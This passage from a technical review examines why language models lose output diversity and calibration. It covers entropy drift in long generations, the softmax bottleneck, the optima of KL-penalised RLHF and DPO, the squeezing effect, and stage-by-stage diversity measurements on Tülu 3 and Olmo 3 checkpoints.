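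Here *p̂* is the model and *p*\* is the distribution of human text. A perfect model passes because the two sides are then the same quantity. Too much entropy tends to produce incoherent text, and too little produces repetition. Cao and colleagues found a low-entropy sample from Qwen2.5-14B that had turned into a numbered list of tropical storms, and a high-entropy sample that was a jumble of symbols and code fragments.

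In the base models studied, log loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly as the text went on, while the entropy of generated text kept rising. During training, the model always predicts the next token from human text, but during generation it predicts from its own output, so one odd token becomes part of the context for everything after it.

Cao and colleagues use a deliberately simple model to predict how fast this improves with more data. The model is trained on *m* tokens and stores how often each one occurred. It generates normally until it produces a token that occurred only once in training, then switches to a higher-entropy distribution. If the chance of producing such a token is *q* per step, average entropy rises roughly in proportion to *q* times the number of steps.

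Word frequencies roughly follow a power law, in which the token at rank *i* has a probability proportional to 1/*i*^α. Tokens seen exactly once mostly have a probability near 1/*m*, which puts them around rank *m*^(1/α). There are therefore about *m*^(1/α) of them, and each makes up 1/*m* of the sample. Dividing the first number by *m* gives

$$q \propto m^{1/\alpha - 1}$$

Ten times as much data cuts *q* by more than half when α = 1.5, but by only about a fifth when α = 1.1. The reduction is smaller at α = 1.1 because a larger corpus keeps adding new rare tokens.

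To test the prediction, Cao and colleagues gave base models the first 128 tokens of human-written texts and let them continue, up to a limit of 1,024 tokens. They used 5,000 texts from each of three datasets. The models came from four families (Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Llama 2 and Pythia) and had 0.4 to 72 billion parameters. The exponents in this table describe how calibration error changes with model size. An exponent of −0.35 means that a model ten times larger has a bit less than half the error.

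| Dataset | Power law α | Predicted exponent | Llama 2 and Pythia | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText (encyclopedia articles) | 0.918 | 0.089 | about 0.0 | about −0.13 |
| WritingPrompts (stories) | 1.114 | −0.10 | about 0.0 | about −0.13 |
| CodeContests (programs) | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

Calibration improved very slowly with size on prose and faster on code, as expected from the argument. At an exponent of −0.10, a tenfold reduction in error would take ten billion times as much data. However, these results cover only three datasets, and code differs from prose in other ways, such as its strict syntax. The formula applies only when α is above 1, so the positive exponent for WikiText is best read as a prediction of little or no improvement.

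The newer families did better than the older ones. Cao and colleagues suspect this is due to changes in the pretraining data, especially a midtraining step on cleaner, less varied text. If they are right, midtraining removes some of the tail before post-training begins. They could not check this because Pythia is the only one of the four families with public training details.

Cao and colleagues also compared the base models with their instruction-tuned versions, leaving out Pythia, which has none. Tuning generally lowered entropy and raised log loss on human text, much as lowering the temperature did. In Qwen2.5, the larger models changed more, and the largest ended up with too little entropy, but that pattern did not hold across families. In Llama 3, tuning seemed to increase the calibration error, which they suspect came from a problem with the tokenizer settings.

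Log loss on human text measures coverage, because it rises sharply when a model gives very low probability to something people write. But it also rises if a tuned model's style differs from that of Wikipedia or amateur fiction, so some of the increase may not be lost variety. The comparison also doesn't separate the stages of post-training. The trade-off may be avoidable, since Cao and colleagues prove that an idealized procedure could lower entropy without raising log loss.

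### The smoothing account of the tail

The rare-token argument explains why odd tokens do so much harm, but it takes for granted that the model gives them some probability. Hewitt and colleagues trace that probability to forward KL. A model that gives a token almost no probability suffers an enormous loss if the token then appears, and nobody can say exactly which tokens are impossible in a given context. Developers also often train on each text only once, so nearly every prediction concerns unfamiliar text. The safest policy is to leave a little probability on everything. Hewitt and colleagues describe the result as a mixture:

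$$P_{\text{model}} = \lambda P^* + (1 - \lambda) Q$$

*P*\* is the true distribution, *Q* is a nearly uniform distribution over the whole vocabulary, and λ is close to 1. With λ = 0.8, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a uniform *Q*, every token gets a probability of at least four millionths. Each of these minimums is negligible, but they add up to a fifth of the total probability.

A uniform *Q* would not cause any order faults, because each valid token would have the same floor as the invalid ones plus some probability of its own. Order faults appear when *Q* is uneven. If *Q* varies by up to 50% in either direction, an invalid token can have a probability of six in a million, and a valid token whose true probability is below five in a million can rank beneath it. So the account can explain why rare valid tokens are mixed with invalid ones far down the list, but not why an invalid token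 would have a probability of several percent.

Hewitt and colleagues illustrated the harm with a much older kind of model, which predicts each word from counts of five-word sequences. They mixed in a uniform distribution, and the text became nonsense as soon as the model drew a word that had never followed the previous four in its training text. The last four words then formed a sequence the model had never seen, so the next word came from the uniform distribution alone.

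Their main experiments tested η-sampling, a cutoff rule based on the account. The rule lowers its probability threshold when entropy is high. Human judges compared long texts from GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019, and preferred η-sampling in 53% of cases and top-p in 40%. This result supports the account only indirectly, since the rule could work well for other reasons.

More recent measurements support one part of the account and count against another. Cao and colleagues formalize the same idea of derailment by rare tokens in a simplified setting, and the rise in entropy they found in much newer models is consistent with it. But Banayeeanzade and colleagues measured a tail that keeps falling with rank, while a nearly uniform *Q* should produce a nearly flat one. The true smoothing component probably favours some tokens over others, which would make order faults more common. However,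 Banayeeanzade and colleagues measured post-trained models, and post-training may have changed the tail.

### What the output layer cannot represent

A language model may be unable to produce some distributions, however long it is trained. It represents the text so far as a list of *d* numbers, called the hidden state, and each token has its own fixed list of *d* numbers, called its output embedding. The token's logit is the dot product of the two lists. In GPT-2 models, *d* is around a thousand, while the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so the model cannot set all the logits independently.

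*Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) named this limit. The true log-probabilities of every token in every context can be arranged in a table. If the rank of that table, roughly the number of independent patterns it contains, exceeds *d* + 1, a model with hidden states of size *d* must get the token probabilities wrong in at least one context. The claim that human language has such a high rank is a hypothesis, but researchers still take the limit seriously. *MultiHashFormer* (2026), which presents a new language model design, restates the result.

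Chang and McCallum found a version of the problem that a larger hidden state would not fix. Embeddings of related words often form a parallelogram, in which Paris − France equals Berlin − Germany. Rearranging the terms gives a constraint on the logits in every context:

$$z_{\text{Paris}} + z_{\text{Germany}} = z_{\text{France}} + z_{\text{Berlin}}$$

Suppose the output embeddings of "Paris", "France", "Germany" and "Berlin" form a parallelogram, with "Paris" and "Germany" at opposite corners. If "Paris" and "Germany" are the two valid next words and both have a logit of 10, the logits of "France" and "Berlin" must add up to 20, so one of these invalid words must be at least as probable as the valid ones. *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks* (2023) explains that this happens because the output embeddings are the same in every context. Real embeddings form only approximate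 parallelograms, so a model has some room to separate the words, but it may not learn to do so.

Chang and McCallum fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on sentences that mention two places or people and then refer to one of them. One sentence described visiting Paris and Germany and preferring one of them. For the preferred place, the model assigned probabilities of 0.893 to "Paris", 0.045 to "France" and 0.033 to "Germany". Ranking "France" above "Germany" is an order fault, and the distribution also has a severe shape fault. With a modified output layer that combines several softmax distributions, the probabilities were 0.544 for "Paris", 0.389 for "Germany" and 0.064 for "France".

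This fine-tuning kept the output embeddings fixed so that the model could not just memorize the pairs. Full training might have adjusted the embeddings and reduced the problem. On ordinary web text, the modified layer lowered perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, by only about 2%, from 18.72 to 18.29. The gain was up to five times larger in the most ambiguous contexts. So the bottleneck raises perplexity only slightly on average, but it raises it more at the steps where several different continuations are valid.

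Finlayson and colleagues connected the bottleneck with cutoff rules. Suppose a model never understates a token's true probability by more than 1%. Tokens with a true probability of zero can then receive at most 1% of the total probability, so any token given more than 1% must be possible. A cutoff at that level would remove every impossible token, along with many rare valid ones.

They then built a sampler that can drop a token while keeping a less probable one. It uses the output embeddings to determine which true distributions could have led a well-trained model to the same probabilities, and it keeps a token only if all of those distributions give it some probability. In a toy example with three tokens, it rejects one with probability 0.33 and keeps one with probability 0.17.

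With strict cutoffs, this sampler raised a score for similarity to human text by about 2 to 3 points out of 100 on four sizes of GPT-2. It had no consistent advantage at the usual settings, and human judges only narrowly preferred it. The score improved as the sampler used more information from the embeddings, which is fair evidence that the bottleneck causes some of GPT-2's errors in ordering tokens.

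These experiments don't establish how much the bottleneck matters in current models. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that ordinary cutoff rules already hide many of its effects, which would explain why developers have given it little attention. Cao and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that it causes much of the drift in long prose, because larger models usually have larger hidden states, but their entropy rose almost as fast as in smaller models. The parallelogram problem could still persist with larger hidden states, though.

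### How one distribution can be too sharp and too spread out

Cao and colleagues found too much entropy in base models, while Banayeeanzade and colleagues describe distributions that are too concentrated. A single distribution can have both faults if its head is too sharp and its tail too heavy. In the earlier example, the valid answers A, B and C have probabilities of 0.70, 0.15 and 0.05. If the remaining 10% is spread evenly over 1,000 invalid tokens instead of two, entropy rises from 0.96 to 1.6, well above the 1.10 of an even choice among A, B and C, but diversity among the valid answers stays at 0.64.

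The length of the answer determines which fault a user notices. A one-token answer nearly always comes from the head of the distribution, so repeated requests for a city return the same few names. In a long text, the small chance of drawing a token from the tail at each step adds up, so the model will probably draw at least one.

The two groups also used different standards and mostly different models. Entropy calibration compares a model with human text, whereas shape calibration compares it with an even spread over valid answers. A base model could therefore match human text exactly and still be too concentrated by the second standard. Cao and colleagues mainly measured base models, while Banayeeanzade and colleagues found sharp heads largely in post-trained ones. So there is little evidence that pretraining alone makes the head sharper than human text, apart from special cases such as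 Paris and Germany.

Correcting the total entropy does not necessarily fix either fault. If the 10% in the example went to six invalid tokens instead of 1,000, entropy would be 1.09, almost exactly the ideal value, but the head and the total probability of valid tokens would be unchanged. Lowering the temperature shrinks the tail but makes the head even sharper. Instruction tuning may do something similar, since it also lowered entropy and raised log loss in most of Cao and colleagues' comparisons. But those totals don't separate changes in the tail from changes among the valid alternatives in the head.

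## What the post-training objectives predict

Each training objective has an optimum, the distribution that would score best on it. Comparing the optimum with the base model shows which answers perfect training would favour, which can help predict which answers lose probability during tuning. Real training stops short of the optimum, and can produce a narrower distribution than the optimum.

### Supervised fine-tuning on one answer per prompt

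SFT uses the same loss as pretraining, so if a prompt came with many example answers, the optimal model's probabilities would match the frequencies of those answers. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) point out in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that with a single example answer, the loss is lowest when that answer has a probability of 1. In the earlier example, the valid answers A, B and C have probabilities of 0.70, 0.15 and 0.05, and the invalid answers X and Y have probabilities of 0.08 and 0.02. Perfect training on A alone would give A all the probability. Validity would be 1, but diversity would fall from 0.64 to 0.33, the lowest possible score with three valid answers. Order calibration would hold only trivially, because B, C, X and Y would all have zero probability.

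Before training reaches that point, the other tokens still have a ranking. Each step of gradient descent lowers the logits of A's competitors in proportion to their probabilities, so B falls most, then X, then C. This shrinks the gaps between their logits, but if the steps are small and nothing else moves the logits, the ranking doesn't change. X stays above C, so the order fault remains.

A real model uses the same parameters for different prompts. If a thousand prompts ask for a city in slightly different words and their example answers name many different cities, the model can learn that many cities are acceptable. So how much SFT narrows a model depends on how much the answers to similar prompts vary and how often training repeats each one. When other models write the answers, as they did for Olmo 3, SFT also trains the new model to reproduce whatever narrowness those models have.

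### The optimum under a KL penalty

RLHF and RLVR commonly maximize the average reward minus a KL penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}\left[r(y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, P_{\text{ref}})$$

Here *r*(*y*) is the reward for answer *y*, *P* is the model in training and *P*_ref is the reference model, usually the model that SFT produced. To find the best *P*, set the derivative with respect to each answer's probability to zero while keeping the sum of the probabilities at 1. For every answer, *r*(*y*) − β ln *P*(*y*) + β ln *P*_ref(*y*) must then equal the same constant, which gives

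$$P_{\text{opt}}(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, P_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where *Z* rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use this result to compare any two answers:

$$\ln \frac{P_{\text{opt}}(y_1)}{P_{\text{opt}}(y_2)} = \ln \frac{P_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

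Suppose the reference model finds two answers equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1. At β = 0.05, the better answer becomes *e*², or about 7.4, times as likely as the other, so it gets 88% of the probability and the other gets 12%. At β = 0.01, the better answer gets more than 99.99%. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a commonly used value, it is more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. These values of β are meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards, since multiplying every reward by ten is equivalent to dividing β by ten.

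The reward can also reverse the reference model's ranking. If one answer is nine times as likely as another under the reference model, the optimum makes the second answer more likely once its reward is higher by more than β ln 9, or about 0.11 at β = 0.05.

When two answers have equal rewards, the last term is zero and the ratio of their probabilities stays at its reference value for every positive β. This case matters most for RLVR, where a checker typically gives 1 to every correct answer and 0 to every incorrect one. The table first applies such a reward to the five answers. It then applies a graded reward like one from a learned reward model, with 1.00 for A, 0.95 for B, 0.90 for C, 0.50 for X and 0.20 for Y. The last row uses the same graded rewards, except that the reward model mistakenly gives X 1.05.

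| Reward | A | B | C | X | Y | Validity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Correct or incorrect, β = 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Graded, β = 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Graded, X overrated, β = 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.45 |

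A perfect checker repairs the order fault and leaves the shape fault unchanged. Entropy falls from 0.96 to 0.65 only because the invalid answers are gone. If RLVR makes a model's correct answers less varied than the reference model's, this optimum can't explain it. The graded reward also repairs the order fault, but small differences in the scores of good answers make the shape fault worse. If the reward overrates a single answer, it creates a more serious order fault than the reference model had.

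### From whole answers to single tokens

A token's probability is the total probability of all the answers that continue from it. Adding up the optimum over those continuations gives the next-token distribution after a partial answer *s*:

$$P_{\text{opt}}(v \mid x, s) \propto P_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x, s) \times \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, s, v)}\left[e^{r(y)/\beta}\right]$$

The optimum multiplies each token's reference probability by the average of *e*^(*r*/β) over the reference model's possible continuations. Because of the exponential, this average depends mostly on the highest-reward continuations when β is small. Suppose a risky token leads to a reward of 1 in a tenth of cases and 0 otherwise, while a safe token always leads to 0.5. At β = 1, the safe token is multiplied by 1.65 and the risky one by 1.17. At β = 0.1, the risky token's multiplier is about 15 times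 the safe one's, although its average reward is only 0.1.

With a correct-or-incorrect reward, the weight is 1 + *s*ᵥ(*e*^(1/β) − 1), where *s*ᵥ is the share of the reference model's continuations from token *v* that turn out correct. An invalid token has a weight of 1. A valid token from which the reference model succeeds once in a million attempts has a weight of 1.02 at β = 0.1, so its probability barely rises relative to invalid tokens. Since a token can be valid even if the reference model almost never finishes the answer correctly from it, the optimum repairs an order fault between whole answers more easily than one between tokens.

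As β approaches zero, each token's probability approaches the share of the reference model's correct answers that begin with that token. Shape calibration requires the probability to equal the share of all correct answers that begin with it. The two shares are generally equal only if the reference model already spreads its probability evenly over the correct answers.

### How a small majority becomes a large one

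The usual reward model in RLHF assumes that raters prefer *y*₁ to *y*₂ with a probability that depends on the difference in reward, following the Bradley–Terry formula. If a share *p* of raters prefer *y*₁, the fitted difference is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Substituting this into the ratio above gives

$$\frac{P_{\text{opt}}(y_1)}{P_{\text{opt}}(y_2)} = \frac{P_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

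*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives this result and puts the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1. If the reference model is neutral between two answers and 60% of raters prefer one, the optimal model gives that answer about 98% of the time at β = 0.1. If 80% prefer it, the figure is 99.9999%. The model would reproduce the raters' split only at β = 1.

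Slocum and colleagues argue that the same mechanism would remove harmless variation, such as the choice between two synonyms. The size of this effect depends heavily on β. A 51% preference for one synonym grows to 60% at β = 0.1 and to 98% at β = 0.01.

Some amplification is desirable. If every rater would prefer the same answer after careful thought, but each makes a mistake a fifth of the time, the data will contain an 80% preference, and the model should choose the majority answer nearly always. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in HH-RLHF, the preference dataset they used, and that much of this is probably random error. The formula depends only on *p*, so its result is the same whether the minority is mistaken or has different tastes.

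DPO is designed to reach the same optimum, but its data often have only one label per pair, as Olmo 3's did. The observed preference for the chosen answer is then 100%, and the best-fitting difference in reward is infinite. If a model could fit every pair separately, DPO would keep pushing the rejected answer's probability towards zero relative to the chosen answer's, at any value of β. In practice, shared parameters and a finite number of training steps limit how far this goes.

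### Whether raters favour familiar text

Majority amplification needs some imbalance among good answers to work on. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose a source that would affect nearly every preference dataset. Citing psychological research on familiarity and ease of processing, they argue that people prefer typical text even when it is no better. They write the reward as

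$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \ln P_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

plus a noise term that is the same for every answer to a prompt and so has no effect. Here α is the strength of the typicality bias. The optimum becomes

$$P_{\text{opt}}(y) \propto P_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

Among answers of equal true quality, a positive α widens every gap in log-probability, as lowering the temperature would. If the reference model assigns a higher probability to an invalid answer than to a valid one, a positive α also increases that advantage, which the true reward then has to offset.

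To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated correctness and helpfulness separately. The answer with the higher likelihood under a base model tended to get the higher helpfulness rating, with an estimated α of 0.57 using likelihoods from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5. An answer's chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating was 17 to 19 percentage points greater when the difference in likelihood was one standard deviation above average than when it was one standard deviation below.

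In a further test of four preference datasets with five other base models, the preferred answer was more likely under the base model 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. This test is weaker evidence about human taste because it did not hold correctness constant and GPT-4 labeled one of the datasets.

The HelpSteer result is good evidence that reward and likelihood are correlated, but it doesn't fully establish that raters are biased toward likely text. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness. If clearer answers are also more likely under a base model, raters may have been rewarding clarity rather than likelihood.

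The size of the effect is also uncertain, because Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-likelihood per token, while the formula uses the log-likelihood of the whole answer. Putting their estimate of 0.57 directly into the formula at β = 0.1 gives an exponent of 6.7, which would sharpen the distribution drastically. For 100-token answers, though, the equivalent α is 0.0057 and the exponent is only 1.06. The bias could still matter between answers that differ a lot in familiarity. If one answer's average log-likelihood per token is 0.5 higher, the bias multiplies its odds by about 17 at any length. But the reference model would already favour that answer enormously, so the bias would add little to the preference.

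### Whether a KL penalty prevents collapse

GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that under common settings, even perfect training would produce a model with little variety, because the optimum itself is narrow. With unequal rewards and a small β, nearly all the probability goes to the highest-reward answer. When correct answers have equal rewards, one that was rare in the reference model stays rare relative to the others.

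In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They trained one model to write subtly flawed reasoning steps and another to detect them, and they wanted the first model to keep producing varied errors. They derive the same optimum and prove that, if the reference model gives every option some probability, a finite KL penalty ensures that the optimum does too. They describe this as preventing mode collapse.

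Both results are correct because the two groups define collapse differently. Juneja and colleagues consider a distribution collapsed when some options have a probability of exactly zero, and *e*^(*r*/β) is never zero. If the rewards span a range *R*, each answer keeps at least *e*^(−*R*/β) of its reference probability. Their error-writing model had rewards from −1 to 1, so with a KL penalty of β = 0.1, each answer is guaranteed to keep about two billionths of its reference probability. GX-Chen and colleagues consider a distribution varied only if every high-reward answer has a high probability.

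The stricter standard is more useful for someone sampling from a model. In the example with a reward gap of 0.1 and β = 0.01, the second answer keeps a probability of about one in 22,000. A user who draws 100 answers has less than a 0.5% chance of seeing it, so for any ordinary purpose it is outside the valid support.

The KL penalty reduces collapse compared with having no penalty. Without it, the optimum puts all probability on the highest-scoring answer whenever there is a single best one. Slocum and colleagues still blame the penalty, because it rewards both spreading probability out and staying close to the reference model, which a developer might want to set separately. A larger β gives more variety but also brings back the reference model's errors.

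Reversing the direction of the penalty helps in one of the two cases. GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each sampled answer against others for the same prompt, may in practice penalize forward KL by accident. They derive the optimum for that penalty:

$$P_{\text{opt}}(y) = \frac{\beta\, P_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

where Λ is a constant above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. Equal rewards again leave the reference ratio unchanged. With a reward gap of 0.1, however, two equally likely answers end at 81% and 19% for β = 0.05, and at 95% and 5% for β = 0.01. The weaker answer's share eventually shrinks in proportion to β, whereas under reverse KL it shrinks exponentially. GX-Chen and colleagues consider the direction of the penalty less important than its strength and the sizes of the rewards,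 but at small β it makes a large difference to answers that score slightly below the best.

### How training can overshoot the optimum

When several answers share the top reward and there is no penalty, the objective has many optima. Any division of the probability among the correct answers scores equally well, so the path of training decides which one the model approaches. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed that path for a model that chooses directly among a set of outcomes and follows the exact gradient in very small steps. They found that

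$$\frac{d}{dt} \ln \frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

where *a*ᵢ is the advantage of outcome *i*, meaning its reward minus the model's current average reward. Two correct answers have the same advantage, but the likelier one gets a larger update because the model produces it more often. Its lead therefore grows, and the next update is more unequal still.

This can narrow a distribution considerably before training ends. Suppose the model starts from the five answers in the example, with a reward of 1 for A, B and C and 0 for X and Y. The equation predicts that by the time validity has risen from 0.90 to 0.99, the odds of A against C will have risen from 14:1 to about 60:1, and diversity will have fallen from 0.64 to 0.44. The optimum with a KL penalty would keep diversity at 0.64.

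Sinha and colleagues call the eventual collapse unavoidable. With equal rewards, it becomes very slow because the advantage of every correct answer approaches zero as errors disappear. They also state that the equation holds regardless of KL regularization, but a penalized objective adds a term that moves the ratio back towards its reference value. In their idealized setting, exact training with a positive β would eventually restore the reference ratio between equally rewarded answers. With a small β this effect is weak, and training may well stop before the ratio is restored.

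The penalized objective gives the model only a weak incentive to keep C. It equals β ln *Z* − β KL(*P* ‖ *P*_opt), so training minimizes the reverse KL divergence from the model to the optimum. If the model dropped C entirely and kept the other correct answers in proportion, the divergence would be only 0.057. At β = 0.05, the objective would fall by less than 0.003, compared with the reward of 1 for a correct answer. Random variation between batches of samples could easily hide a difference this small.

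*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2026) attributes the loss of diversity to this reverse KL. GX-Chen and colleagues dispute the general form of this argument. They argue that a flexible enough model reaches the same target whichever direction of KL it minimizes. That is true if training converges, but if it stops early or the model cannot represent the target, the direction affects which alternatives are missing.

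### The squeezing effect

Penalizing a bad answer can also take probability away from good ones. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and training lowers the log-probability of the third. The gradient of that log-probability with respect to the three logits is (−0.6, −0.3, 0.9). A step of size 1 in the opposite direction adds 0.6 to the first logit and 0.3 to the second, and subtracts 0.9 from the third. After the softmax, the probabilities are about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.03, so the second token loses probability even though training didn't penalize it.

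Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a thesis that incorporates work with Danica Sutherland, calls this the squeezing effect. It arises because the step raises every unpenalized logit in proportion to the token's own probability. The most probable token gets the largest boost, and any token with a below-average boost loses ground once the softmax rescales the total to 1. For a small step against token *k*, another token *i* gains only if

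$$p_i > \sum_j p_j^2 - p_k$$

Here the threshold is 0.46 − 0.10 = 0.36, which the first token exceeds and the second does not. If the distribution is even, the threshold is zero and every other token gains. Squeezing is therefore strongest when the model is already confident and the penalized token is unlikely.

In the example with five answers, one such step against X lowers its probability from 0.08 to 0.02 and raises A's from 0.70 to 0.83. C falls from 0.05 to 0.03 but now ranks above X, which repairs the order fault. Validity rises from 0.90 to 0.97, while diversity drops from 0.64 to 0.54. Such a step preserves the ranking of the tokens it does not penalize but widens the gaps between them, so a step against Y would leave X further ahead of C.

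DPO always penalizes the rejected answer and reinforces the chosen one together. At the first token where the answers differ, both still follow the same text, so the side effects on other logits cancel and the chosen answer's token gains probability. After that point, DPO penalizes the rejected answer's tokens in contexts that the chosen answer never reaches. Nothing offsets the squeezing there, and shared parameters can spread it to other text.

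In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) trained Pythia-410M, a small open model, with DPO on human preference data and measured how the probabilities shifted. The log-probability of the rejected answers fell by 26.35, as intended, but that of the chosen answers also fell, by 11.90, making them about 150,000 times less probable. The log-probability of the model's own top answer rose by 5.85, and that of the rest of the distribution fell by 24.76. DPO's loss measures only the gap between chosen and rejected answers, which improved by 14.45 even though the chosen answers became less probable.

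These figures closely fit the squeezing effect, and the optimum that RLHF and DPO share does not require them. But they come from a 410-million-parameter model after five or six passes over the data, so they don't show how large the effect is in a big model with a shorter training run.

Reinforcement learning also penalizes failed answers, and Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPS*, extend the argument to GRPO. They propose that when training lowers the probability of unlikely failures, that probability goes mainly to the answer that is already most likely rather than to other correct answers. This squeezing should be milder under GRPO than under DPO, because GRPO samples its failures from the current model, while DPO's rejected answers come from a fixed dataset and can become extremely unlikely as training continues. Even so, an answer sampled under GRPO can contain very unlikely tokens.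 Huo and colleagues found that further GRPO training did not steadily increase the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts. Squeezing would explain that result, but so would the advantage that Sinha and colleagues found for answers the model already produces often.

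## Comparing checkpoints from one training pipeline

In theory, every stage of post-training can narrow the range of a model's answers. To measure how much each stage narrows it, researchers need checkpoints, which are versions of one model saved between stages.

Many earlier studies compared only finished models. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) used open models to simulate groups of people, for example by asking which colour each simulated person associated with a word. No model matched the variety among real people, and models with preference training were generally less varied than the models paired with them. But several pairs differed in more than preference training. One pair compared Mistral's own instruction-tuned model with Zephyr, which Hugging Face trained separately from the same base model, so different SFT data could explain the gap.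 Another compared Llama 2's base model with its chat version, which had both SFT and RLHF. The Tülu 2 pair isolated the effect of preference training better, because both models came from one pipeline and differed only in DPO.

### Predictability in two games

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, also tested intermediate checkpoints. They started with Llama 3.1 and measured the models produced by Tülu 3, a post-training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, after SFT, DPO and the final reinforcement learning stage.

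In one test, a model picks one of seven hiding places and a program guesses which. The program reads the model's next-token probabilities and always guesses the most likely place, so the share of rounds it wins estimates the average probability of that place. This is a direct measure of the distribution's shape. All seven places are valid, so an ideal model gives each a probability of one seventh. In rock paper scissors, the program plays whatever beats the model's most likely move, so its win rate estimates that move's average probability.

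| Version of Llama 3.1 | Hiding, 8B | Hiding, 70B | Rock paper scissors, 8B | Rock paper scissors, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly even choice | 14.3% | 14.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Base model | 33.1% | 24.5% | 47.9% | 49.4% |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | 59.1% | 46.9% | 51.4% | 47.7% |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | 75.0% | 65.1% | 58.1% | 55.2% |
| Tülu 3 after reinforcement learning | 77.6% | 66.8% | 61.4% | 55.9% |
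| Meta's own Llama 3.1 Instruct | 56.5% | 69.0% | 57.8% | 67.1% |

In the hiding game, SFT caused the most distortion, adding 26 percentage points for the small model and 22 for the large one, while DPO added 16 and 18. In rock paper scissors, DPO caused the most, adding about 7 points at both sizes. SFT added less than 4 for the small model and slightly improved the large one. Reinforcement learning added little in either game. So the stage that causes the most distortion can depend on the task, even for the same checkpoints.

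The base models' answers were already uneven before tuning. When West and Potts asked for a random integer from 0 to 10, both the base and tuned models answered 7 most often, but 7 was far less dominant in the base models.

The last row illustrates why comparing finished models is a poor way to judge individual training stages. In the hiding game, Meta's recipe appears to cause less distortion than Tülu 3's at 8 billion parameters but more at 70 billion, and these figures don't isolate the effect of any one part of either recipe.

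### Three series of Olmo 3 models

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison of stages. It measures 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B from three series that share one base model. The Think series learns to write out its reasoning before answering, while the Instruct series answers directly. Both go through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The six models in the RL-Zero series are trained with reinforcement learning straight from the base model, without SFT or DPO.

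The tests covered 15 tasks, including summarization, mathematics, programming, story writing and questions about contested values. Most tasks had about 500 prompts, and each model answered every prompt 16 times. Karouzos and colleagues removed any written reasoning and computed the embedding diversity of the final answers. This table gives the average change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity:

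| Series | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Instruct series started its SFT from the Think SFT checkpoint, which had only 38% of the base model's diversity left. Diversity rose to 62% after the second round of SFT, then fell to 39% after DPO and finally to 34%. Comparing only the base model with the Instruct SFT checkpoint would therefore wrongly suggest that SFT simply removed 38% of the base model's diversity.

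The second round of SFT made answers more varied on 13 of the 15 tasks. Since the first round had reduced variety, this is strong evidence that SFT's effect on diversity depends on the training data. It doesn't show how much diversity would remain if a developer trained the base model directly on the Instruct data. The figure could be higher than 62%, because the Think data would not have narrowed the model's answers first, or lower, because some of the variety may come from mixing two styles of training.

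Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the number of sources. Only two models wrote the Think answers, while the Instruct data drew on several sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. This fits the prediction that SFT reproduces the narrowness of the models it imitates. However, the Instruct data also left out written reasoning and added examples of calling software functions, which could also have contributed to the difference. Isolating the effect of the number of sources would require training one base model several times on the same prompts and varying only how many models wrote the answers.

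Some of the recovered variety may also be undesirable. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, a judge model preferred the Think SFT checkpoint's summaries to the reference summaries 97% of the time, compared with 20% for the Instruct SFT checkpoint's.

### What DPO and reinforcement learning added

DPO removed far more diversity from Instruct than from Think, even as a share of what each had left. Instruct lost 23 of its remaining 62 points (37%), while Think lost only 4 of its 38 (about 11%).

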